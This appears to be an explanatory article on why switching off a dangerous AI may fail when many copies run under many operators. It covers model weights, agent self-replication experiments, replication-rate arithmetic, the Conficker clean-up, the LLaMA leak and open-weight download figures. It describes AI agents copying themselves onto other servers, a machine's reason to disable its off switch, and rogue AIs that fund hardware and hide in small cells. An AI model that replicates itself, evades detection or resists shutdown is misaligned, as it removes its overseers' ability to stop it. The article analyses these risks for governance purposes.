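# Why "just turn it off" may not stop a dangerous AI: many copies, many operators

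## What it takes to run an AI model and to stop one

Switching off a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system works when one operator runs it on machines that operator controls. It may not work when many people, companies and governments each run the same system on their own machines, because no single switch reaches all of them. People often answer warnings about dangerous AI by saying it can always be switched off, but how far that holds depends on how big the system is, what hardware it needs, how quickly it can be copied and who controls the machines.

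The worry behind the debate is *loss of control*, in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system that acts on its own. In September 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems, according to Hall's *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* Members of both parties in the US Congress had already proposed a law on the subject that summer.

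### Weights, copies and agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, usually over weeks or months on thousands of chips, and saves them in a file called the *model weights*.

Running the finished model is called *inference*. Software loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which can run AI models fast enough to be useful. It cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats. None of this alters the weights or uses them up. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

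A *copy* is one set of the weights loaded on hardware and able to run. A file containing the weights on a disk is a *stored copy*. Cutting the power to a server stops the copy running on it but leaves the stored copy on the disk, so someone can load it again when the server is turned back on. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and these are called *open-weight models*. Developers of *closed models* do not publish the weights and instead sell access over the internet or under a private licence.

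By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. An *agent* is a model joined to a *harness*, ordinary software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. If the model outputs a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the input and sends it all back to the model for the next step. A harness can be very simple. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave several closed models a harness that had only one tool, the command line, and approved every command automatically. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, because the same model can pose different risks when it answers single questions and when it works in a loop.

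The parts of an agent can run on different machines. With a closed model, the harness may run on a customer's computer while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can halt the agent by refusing its requests. To run independently on a new machine, an agent needs its weights, harness and prompt (its written instructions) on that machine. When an agent itself sets up such a working copy on another machine, researchers call it *self-replication*.

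### How much hardware a copy needs

The size of the weights follows from one line of arithmetic, which Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, sets out:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the bits per parameter determine how precisely the file stores each one. Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each one to 4 bits reduces that to 13.5 GB.

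Real conversions are somewhat larger because engineers keep some parts at higher precision. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) says its 4-bit version of this model is about 2.5 times smaller than the original, which implies roughly 22 GB. Another conversion, made for the inference program NInfer, is 17.5 GB. The rounding has little effect on the model's performance. When NVIDIA compared its 4-bit version with an 8-bit one on nine tests, no score differed by more than half a point.

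A running copy also needs working memory. Most of it usually goes to a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, so the chips don't have to recompute them for each new token. In Raschka's example, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB for its weights at 16 bits and almost 5 GB more for one conversation of about 33,000 tokens. Each additional conversation needs its own cache but uses the same weights. Temporary buffers take additional memory.

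A capable model can run on one or two data-centre chips. Air and colleagues ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single A100, which rents for one to two dollars an hour. They ran a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on two H100s, which together rent for five to eight dollars an hour.

The weights of that larger model take up about 119 GB, or 952 gigabits, so a link that carries 1 gigabit per second can move them in about 16 minutes. The 17.5 GB file would take under two and a half minutes. Both times assume that the link runs at full speed and carries no other traffic. When Air and colleagues had agents copy themselves between servers, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

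### One service on many machines

A commercial service uses far more hardware than a single copy needs, mainly because it has many users at once. It usually runs on servers that each hold eight high-end GPUs with fast connections between them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that, with the largest models, one such server may have too little memory, and may read that memory too slowly, to handle enough users to pay for itself. Engineers therefore split the model across several servers, so the number of servers is not the number of copies. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 12 servers, with 96 GPUs in all.

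DeepSeek's own service was much bigger. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, its two main models occupied about 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak, or 2,224 chips at eight per server, according to company figures that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Stopping copies can be routine for an operator with its own servers. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved some of its servers from the service to research and training.

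An AI model can run on different kinds of chips. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to the company's account of service faults, quoted by InfoQ (2025). Each platform needs its own engineering work, but the model does not depend on any particular chip or building.

### The case for the off switch

The idea of cutting the power is about as old as the idea of thinking machines. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient. He added that people should feel humbled even so.

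The strongest argument that people can turn off a dangerous AI is that it depends on equipment they control. A model is a file, which does nothing until a machine runs it. The machine needs chips, electricity and cooling, and it needs a network connection to affect much beyond its own room. People supply all of these and can withdraw them, and even very capable software cannot run on a server without power. The biggest services run on racks of expensive servers in buildings that are hard to hide, and the operators' staff hold the keys and passwords.

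People who study the worst cases largely accept that an AI system in a known place is easy to shut down. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Hall in September 2026 that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. He also thought local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. Sienicki and Sienicki call disconnection a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis want governments to be able to halt AI development. Their paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while the systems remain inside data centres.

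Vermeer's view of doing the same thing worldwide was very different: "an almost impossible thing to do".

### Five conditions for a full shutdown

A *full shutdown* means that every running copy stops and no one outside the authorities' reach can restart one. This is hard to achieve, and stopping only some of the copies may still prevent a good deal of harm. A full shutdown requires five things together.

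1. Someone notices the danger. Air and colleagues list the traces that a self-replicating agent leaves, among them large file transfers, unusual chip use and network scanning. The trouble is that large transfers and new inference servers are also routine at any company that works with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki add that testing may miss behaviour that appears only under other conditions of use, though automatic limits can cut in before anyone understands what went wrong.

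2. Someone finds every copy. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system through its internet address. With luck the trail leads to a few data centres. It could also lead to consumer hardware or to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and they accept that the search might then be effectively impossible. Copies that an organisation wrongly believes it has retired count as well; *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls these a "shadow population". A stored copy on an unplugged disk gives off no signal at all.

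3. Someone can reach each copy, whether in person, over a network or by legal order. A company can reach its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, or a thief does, the file is in the hands of people whom neither the company nor its government may be able to command. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if a released model fits on a cluster of chips that nobody monitors, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. The prospects are better if only a limited group has the file, since authorities might still stop it from spreading. For agents that spread by themselves, RAND has examined measures as extreme as electromagnetic pulses.

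4. Removal outpaces copying. Suppose each running copy makes *c* new copies a day and lasts *T* days before someone removes it. Each copy then leaves *c* × *T* successors, and the total shrinks only if that product is below one. An agent that needs 30 to 60 minutes per copy could make 24 to 48 a day. Air and colleagues set their copying times against a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. Together those numbers give a product of 240 to 480. That is a ceiling and no forecast, because each new copy needs a server with suitable chips and a way in. Air and colleagues gave their agents deliberately vulnerable targets, and they expect that finding such servers on the open internet would be the main bottleneck. Still, defenders would have to be hundreds of times faster, or the supply of vulnerable servers very small, before removal won.

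5. Someone with the authority to order a shutdown decides in time. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people might have to make this decision before they had all the information. They may also have good reasons to wait. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation with the legal right and the physical access to stop a system, but no workable way to do without it. Vermeer doubted that the incentives favour using a kill switch even where building one is easy. And when agents operate across many organisations with no common authority, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that no party can enforce a shutdown on all of them.

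An operator that runs a closed model only on its own servers knows where the copies are and can reach them, and as long as its security holds, no new ones appear without its consent. It still has to notice the problem and act on it, which can be hard. Once copies run elsewhere, someone also has to find them, reach them and shut them down faster than new ones appear. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that barriers between the parts of a distributed system, monitoring and agreed procedures for joint action can preserve the ability to intervene, provided that people judge those safeguards against the whole system and not one machine at a time.

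### Resisting shutdown and being widely copied

An AI can be hard to switch off for two different reasons. The first is that the system may have a reason to resist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* takes up that example and proposes the unorthodox remedy of making shutdown the system's primary goal. The second reason is that there may be too many copies under too many operators, which can make the AI hard to stop even if no copy resists. Suppose ten thousand people download the same model and it turns out to help its users build weapons. Every copy might stop as soon as its owner pressed a key, but no one could press all ten thousand. A remedy for resistance would not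 help there, because the obstacle is the number of owners and their differing wishes. The two problems can occur together, since a system with a reason to keep running also has a reason to copy itself.

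## Why many copies are harder to stop than one

The argument that many copies are harder to stop than one has four premises. First, each copy can run without the others, so stopping one leaves the rest running. Second, each copy has to be stopped on its own machine, and the attempt can fail because the owner refuses, the address is wrong or nobody knew the copy existed. Third, there may be a great many copies. Fourth, one surviving copy may be enough to start the spread again. Segerie (2024) writes in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that a self-replicating AI "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". If all four premises hold, every extra copy makes a full shutdown less likely, even when each copy is easy to stop.

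Running in many places doesn't always make a system harder to stop. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) suggests that a rogue AI might be too widely distributed to turn off, noting that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. But a single company controls each of those services and can order all its servers to stop. The argument is stronger when the copies belong to many owners, or when they spread without any owner's permission. In experiments by Air and colleagues, a replica needed nothing from the original machine after the transfer finished.

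### One sweep or several

Suppose the authorities stop each of *n* copies with probability *p*, and success with one copy has no bearing on success with another. Then

chance of stopping every copy = *p*ⁿ

If the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, and each attempt is independent, their chance of stopping every copy is 37% for 100 copies and about 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, they would have to fail no more than about once in every 100,000 attempts.

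That describes a single sweep, but the authorities could try again. The table assumes that each survivor faces the same 99% risk in a second sweep and that no new copies appear in between.

| Copies at the start | Chance that one sweep stops all | Average number left after one sweep | Chance that two sweeps stop all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 100 | 37% |

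A third sweep would bring even the last row to 99%. So large numbers alone only slow a shutdown, provided the copies don't move and the searchers keep looking. In practice, the second sweep would probably go worse than the first, because the copies missed the first time are likely to be the best hidden or have the least cooperative owners. New copies may also appear during the search.

### Shared weak points

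Assuming that each copy survives or is stopped independently of the others can make stopping them all look either harder or easier than it is. Copies may share a weak point, such as a server that sends their instructions, an account that pays for their hardware or a software flaw. If targeting that weak point has a 50% chance of stopping every copy, the chance of stopping 1,000 copies in one sweep rises from 0.004% to about 50%.

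Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies are in countries that cooperate fully and ten are in a country that refuses. The average chance of stopping a copy is 99%, but the chance of stopping them all is zero. Counting copies can therefore mislead, and it may be more useful to count the separate obstacles to shutting them down.

Defenders used a shared weak point to disrupt Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, but the disruption was brief. Its machines were controlled by servers at a single hosting facility, and authorities took those servers down in late 2008. The security firm FireEye then registered the internet domains that the machines would contact next, before the criminals could. This worked for about two weeks, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. FireEye could not fund the effort indefinitely, and the criminals regained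 control.

An AI copy that carries its own weights and instructions doesn't need a control server, but it may still depend on something that other copies use, such as the same cloud company or the same way of breaking in. Some of Air and colleagues' agents decided, unprompted, to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the machine they were on. Blocking that download would have stopped this method, but the agents could have gone back to direct copying.

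### Copies that multiply

An AI that copies itself can spread only if each copy leaves more than one successor, on average, before someone removes it. Many attempts may fail, so the count has to include the success rate. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections and call it R:

R = success rate per attempt × lifetime before removal ÷ time per attempt

If each attempt to replicate takes an hour and a copy lasts ten days, the copy makes 240 attempts. At a 6% success rate, R, the average number of successors each copy leaves, is about 14. At 0.1%, R is 0.24, so 1,000 copies would leave about 240 successors, those would leave about 58, and the copies would soon die out. R is 1 at a success rate of 1 in 240, or about 0.42%. If the success rate stayed at 6%, defenders would have to remove copies within about 17 hours to hold R at 1.

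These figures are illustrative, and on the open internet all three inputs are unknown. The 6% comes from laboratory tests on weak servers. The ten days is Mandiant's median for intrusions of any kind. An AI copy might be noticed sooner because it occupies an expensive chip, or it might run for months on a machine nobody looks after. The hour excludes the time spent finding servers. That search would take longer as the easy targets ran out, so R would fall as the number of copies grew.

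Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach the same threshold with an equation adapted from ecology:

τ × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (κ*q* − μ)

Here *N* is the number of active agents, τ the length of an attempt, *q* its chance of success, κ the number of agents a success adds, and μ the fraction of agents lost during one attempt. The population grows when κ*q* exceeds μ. If each success adds one agent and 1 in 240 agents disappears every hour, the break-even success rate is again 0.42%. Unlike R, the equation also gives the speed of growth. At a 6% success rate, the population would double about every 12 hours until servers became scarce.

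Chance matters while there are few copies. If R is 1.1 and each copy makes many attempts with a low chance of success, a population that starts from a single copy has only about an 18% chance of growing instead of dying out. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same branching-process mathematics to agents that ask permission to create more agents. If each agent makes ten requests, an operator who refuses 85% of them still approves 1.5 on average, which is enough for the population to grow. In the paper's simulations, when each agent created an average of three new ones, the populations that escaped took a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents. A fixed limit on the total number of agents contains even a population like that, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends caps on population and spending. Such caps only work on agents that still run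 under the operator's control.

Agents may also do better in groups. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls slightly each time the group doubles. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to keep their numbers steady. A laboratory that tested those 16 would see the population shrink. But if each doubling cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%, the success rate reaches 20% at around 463 agents, and any larger population grows. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect.

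The number 463 is very sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the exponent for the benefit of teamwork lowers it to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and say it does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold. The model also assumes that each agent runs the same risk of removal however many others there are. They suggest letting that risk rise with the number of agents, since a larger population is easier to detect, in which case growth might stop at some ceiling. Few measurements are available. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but by Crawley and Tanaka's account its published results for teams on cybersecurity tasks go up to only 16.

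### Conficker

The computer worm Conficker, a program that spread by itself between Windows machines, gives some idea of how such a clean-up goes. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. Every day the infected machines tried to reach 250 internet domains that the worm generated by formula. Defenders had to block all of them, because the worm's author could send new instructions by registering just one.

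Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009 and blocked nearly all of the worm's domains. The worm's author replied with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day and let infected machines update one another directly. The group made a few mistakes, one of which helped nearly a million machines move to the new version, but it largely kept the author from using the network of infected machines.

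Cleaning the machines went much worse. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* reported that an early count by the group found 4.6 million internet addresses. A year after the worm's release, the Rendon Group put the two oldest versions at about 6 million addresses, or between 5 and 13 million computers. The range is wide because one home computer can appear under several addresses, while a whole company's computers can share one. The newer version did shrink, from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 that December.

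In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tracked the infections until September 2014. In most of the 62 countries they studied, infections peaked around the end of 2010, well over a year after the blocking began. The median decline after that was 37% a year, and at that rate it takes about five years to remove nine-tenths of the infections. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after defenders cut it off from its author. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect. They suspect that some internet providers saw little point in removing a worm that its author could no longer control.

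Conficker is only a loose comparison for AI. It was a small program that ran unnoticed on ordinary computers, whereas a capable model takes up many gigabytes and needs hardware that most homes and offices lack. Far fewer machines could host the model, and their owners would have more reason to notice it. But Conficker could do little once it was cut off from its author, while an AI agent with its own copy of the weights could keep working.

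### Six things that make a system hard to unplug

The number of copies is only part of what makes an AI hard to stop. Officials at the UK Foreign Office once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer, published as *Can't we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that can prevent this. A system doesn't need all six, because enough of any one can prevent shutdown. Sourbut treats whether an AI would want to avoid shutdown as a separate question.

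Two obstacles to shutting down a dangerous AI concern time. *Rapidity* means the system gains power faster than people can react, even if they have a working off switch. *Imperceptibility* means people don't notice its growing power or harmful aims until it is too late. Each makes the other worse, because early warning can make up for slow reactions, and quick reactions can make up for a late warning.

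*Robustness* comes from ordinary good engineering. Software engineers try to avoid any single part whose failure would bring down the whole service, and they plan for someone cutting the power to some of the machines. The spare capacity they build in also means that anyone trying to stop the system has to find and disable more parts, and Sourbut sees no clear remedy for this.

*Dependence* gives people a reason to resist a shutdown, because switching off a system hurts the businesses, public services and individuals that rely on it. The "we" in "we can just unplug it" then includes groups with different interests. *Defence* covers anything that protects a system against an attempt to disable it, from weapons and hacking to propaganda and legal rights. *Expansionism* is growth by copying or by acquiring resources. It tends to bring several of the others with it, because copies act as spares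 for one another, and exponential growth is easy to overlook at first and then very fast.

Sourbut argues mostly by analogy, with cases such as invasive species and banks that are too big to fail, so the list shows how a shutdown could fail but not how likely that is. It also shows that much of the problem could arise without a hostile AI, since developers already have commercial reasons to make their systems fast, reliable and hard to do without. Sourbut expected the first real resistance to a shutdown to come from dependence, including emotional attachment to AI companions, and thought that monitoring and licensing computing power would probably come too late once an AI was replicating at large.

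### Could people shut down roughly human-level rogue AIs?

Segerie's 2024 post, which started a long argument, describes an AI that can earn what its hardware costs, say a dollar an hour for a chip, and can therefore pay for more copies. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, but thought the AI might then persist like an endemic disease. People could download and restart it, or copies could lie dormant on local computers. Shutting down the whole internet would disrupt the supply of food to cities. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% for an AI that could also adapt and hide, though early versions might not be smart enough to avoid being stopped.

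The main sceptic in the discussion granted that a self-replicating superintelligence would be terrible, but thought the danger overrated for AIs at or slightly above human level. Such AIs would live on the fringes of society, with people constantly trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as quickly as the leading laboratories with far less computing power. As they grew, their work and spending would attract more attention from the police and everyone else.

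Others answered that rogue AIs could split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, rather than operate as one large organisation. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks organised that way, even at great expense. This seems a fair reply about whether rogue AIs could survive, but it is less convincing about whether they could grow, since each cell has to stay small to stay hidden.

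The sceptic also thought that even if the AIs could make money from crime, it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending it on chips. The other side countered that one participant had rented three servers, each with eight H100 chips, without an identity check. AIs could also pay people to buy hardware for them, or look for countries with lax rules. The size of the model might make this harder, though. One participant roughly estimated that a 5-terabyte model would need eight to twelve such servers.

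A third objection was that legitimate companies and governments would have far more chips than rogue copies and could run better models on them. Legitimate AI services might also push the price of AI work down to the cost of the hardware, so that rogue copies couldn't earn enough to cover their expenses. Some participants replied that a good hacker could steal computing power, or even the laboratories' latest models. The debate began two years before Air and colleagues had agents break into test servers and copy themselves, so the participants were guessing at abilities that researchers have since begun to measure.

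The two sides ended up closer than they first appeared. The participant who argued hardest that a full shutdown would be difficult did not expect rogue AIs to get even 5% of the world's chips or to rival a well-funded company. The sceptic's points are good reasons to expect a rogue population to stay small, but much weaker reasons to think that anyone could find every copy.

### When a partial shutdown is enough

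Stopping a dangerous AI may not require finding every copy. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, counts a future as good if uncooperative AIs never do more than 10% of all AI work, though it describes the exact figure as somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, society can live with a few surviving copies, much as it lives with computer viruses.

Stopping most of the copies is a reasonable goal when the harm grows with their number and the survivors cannot rebuild. If 1,000 rogue agents are running scams, stopping 990 of them ends most of the fraud. Whether the fraud returns depends on how fast the other ten multiply. If each attempt to make a copy takes an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, the illustrative rate, and each agent lasts ten days, the survivors would be back to 1,000 in about three and a half days. With a success rate of 0.1%, they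 would die out. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, where agents need one another's help, cutting 1,000 agents to 400 would be enough to make their numbers keep falling.

Partial success against the Conficker worm was mostly enough, because its author could do little with the millions of machines that stayed infected. The exception was a version released in April 2009 that sold fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought, according to Asghari and colleagues.

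Partial shutdown is not enough if one copy can do the damage by itself. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs only one working copy, and an order to delete the model would mostly remove copies from people who obey orders. Partial shutdown also fails against an AI so capable that it could recover from a handful of computers. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., in which the players unplugged all the servers internationally after an AI went rogue. Locking everything down took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a way to expand again and that they had lost. They made that judgement in a game, on the assumption that the AI was a superintelligence. A few hidden copies of the roughly human-level AIs in the forum debate would be much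 less dangerous, at least until they improved or someone gave them more hardware.

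## How published model weights spread, and why they cannot be recalled

A model usually ends up with many owners because its developer publishes the weights. On 23 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI began selling access to a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to release its weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Until the release, the public could use the model only through Moonshot's service, so the company could have withdrawn it by closing that service. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. After that, closing the service would have stopped only Moonshot's own copies.

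### From upload to private machine

To release a model, the developer uploads its weights to a public folder called a repository, usually on Hugging Face. Either the developer or Hugging Face can delete the repository, which removes the model from public access if nobody has downloaded the files yet. They may have little time to do so. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 822,000 downloads of one mid-sized Qwen model in its first week.

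Downloading a model's weights normally puts a copy on a disk the developer doesn't own. That copy sends nothing back to the developer, loads without the developer's permission, and doesn't expire. The developer can take down the original and ask people to delete their copies, but it has no technical way to make them.

Some downloaders upload the file to another account or to another platform, such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs in China. They may also share it by BitTorrent, where downloaders send pieces of a file to one another, so no central server has to hold it. Companies often keep an internal copy so they don't have to download the file again. Each platform can delete the copies it hosts, and it can find exact duplicates by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing even one number in the weights changes the checksum, so this method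 misses altered copies.

Compressing a model changes nearly all its numbers, and most of the people who do it have no connection with the developer. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 Qwen conversions in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own report. In *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF*, the user ubergarm offers a 397-billion-parameter model in several sizes, including about 208 GB and about 148 GB, compared with 794 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Each compressed file works without the original. The uploader or the platform can delete it from the site, but Alibaba would have to ask one of them to do so.

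Other people fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Some publish a complete new set of weights. Others publish an *adapter*, a small file of changes that works only with the original model. If the original were deleted, only people who had already saved both could use the adapter. People can also distill a model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. DeepSeek did this to pass some of the abilities of its R1 model to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had nearly 25 million downloads by May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand's data. That smaller model would still run if every copy of R1 disappeared.

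Commercial hosts load published weights on their own servers and sell access. A developer short of computing capacity may want them to. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread K3 well beyond the company's own machines. After a release, commercial hosts are the easiest holders of the weights to reach, because they are registered businesses with customers and known data centres. A host can stop its copies whenever it chooses or when a court orders it to.

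The developer can sometimes restrict hosts legally too. According to LocalAI's *model gallery list*, anyone may use one recent model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for free, but a business selling it as a service needs a licence from Qwen. Many other Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is irrevocable, so when Alibaba released them it gave up the legal right to recall them as well as the practical ability.

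The chain of copies ends on private machines. LocalAI's list includes a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model, compressed to roughly 2 bits per parameter. The download is about 69 GB and the model needs about 39 GB of memory, which a well-equipped desktop computer has. Once installed, it can run without an internet connection. Only the owner or someone who gets into the machine physically, remotely or with a warrant can delete it, and an outsider would first have to know it was there.

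### The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model

Takedown requests did little to stop the weights of Meta's LLaMA models from spreading in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February that year. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, for noncommercial use, rather than publishing them.

About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the model on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, saying it would save the company bandwidth. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files, including Hugging Face, and had GitHub remove a popular tool for downloading them. The requests worked on the pages they named, but people who already had the files kept sharing them, and new links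 replaced the old ones.

Meanwhile, programmers were making the model easier to run. On 10 March, two weeks after the announcement, the software developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run a compressed version of the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. That July, Meta published the weights of its next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

The leak did no known large-scale harm, since the models were weak by later standards. It is still the clearest test so far of whether weights can be recalled, and the conditions were fairly favourable to Meta, which had never permitted public copying, could invoke copyright law, and acted within weeks. A developer that has published its weights on purpose starts from a worse position. Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can also spread them the same way.

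### Downloads, derivatives and countries of origin

The number of published files has grown greatly since LLaMA. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models and put their total downloads from Hugging Face at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of those downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only in late July 2025.

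| Model family | Developer and country | Downloads from Hugging Face | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 942 million | March 2026 |
| Llama | Meta, United States | 476 million | March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | 128 million | January 2026 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | 124 million | January 2026 |
| Kimi (K2.5 only) | Moonshot AI, China | 12 million | May 2026 |

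Other counts give the same order but different numbers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), an academic study, gave China 44% of downloads of popular new models and the United States 28%, according to figures reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Models from individual users, counted separately, had 14%. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, more than three times Lambert and Brand's total for the family's history up to March. Downloads sped up in 2026, but the two counts also differ in what they include. Alibaba has released more than 460 models of many kinds, while Lambert and Brand left out several kinds and filtered unexplained spikes out of their older data.

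The derivatives are just as hard to count. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that more than 113,000 models were derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. By August its count was 151,448, and people were adding between 180 and 210 a day, according to passages that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba's figure that month was over 300,000. Even the lowest of these counts would be too many for anyone to examine one at a time.

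Downloads are heavily concentrated in a few models. In March, Hugging Face found that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of those on the site, took 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face is an American company, so a US court could order it to remove these models, which would make them harder for newcomers to find. The order would not affect files that people already had, or the mirrors on ModelScope. Part of the supply has also moved away from the original developers. Hugging Face reports that independent and unaffiliated developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

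Much less is known about how concentrated commercial hosting is. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand figures for the text that open models processed through it. In January 2026 Chinese models handled 72.7% of that text, with DeepSeek at 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi at 27.2%. These shares show whose models customers chose, but not which companies ran them or where. A Chinese model may well be running on an American company's server, where neither the Chinese government nor the model's developer can switch it off.

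### Why downloads are not running copies

A model's download count on Hugging Face doesn't show how many copies exist. The site counts a download whenever a person or program requests the model's files from its servers, and many requests come from automated tests. A software team's test that fetches a small model 50 times a day and deletes it each time would add over 18,000 downloads in a year without leaving a lasting copy. A hosting company might add only one download by fetching a large model once, storing it internally and loading it on 200 servers.

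The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or about 7 million a day. It can't hold a conversation or run as an agent. By contrast, Lambert and Brand point to a Xiaomi model that went from nothing to 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic within about a month, but its downloads were not correspondingly high.

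In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. In the AI Wire's figures, which cover every kind of model on the site, those above 100 billion parameters account for only 1%. So most of the billions of downloads are of models that nobody would need to shut down. Lambert and Brand find that downloads track other measures of use well. That makes them good for comparing model families, but they are of little use for estimating how many copies someone would have to find.

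DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had been downloaded 24.8 million times by May 2026. Even if only one in 10,000 of those downloads left a file that somebody kept, there would be about 2,500 stored copies. That fraction is a guess, and no one has measured the real one.

### How far behind the unrecallable models are

Open models are only months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, the inability to recall them would matter less, because the most dangerous systems would be closed ones that developers could still withdraw. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using a benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because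 the gap grows by a day for every day without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements of the gap mostly fall between four and ten months. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October, bases its estimate on a comparison of closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

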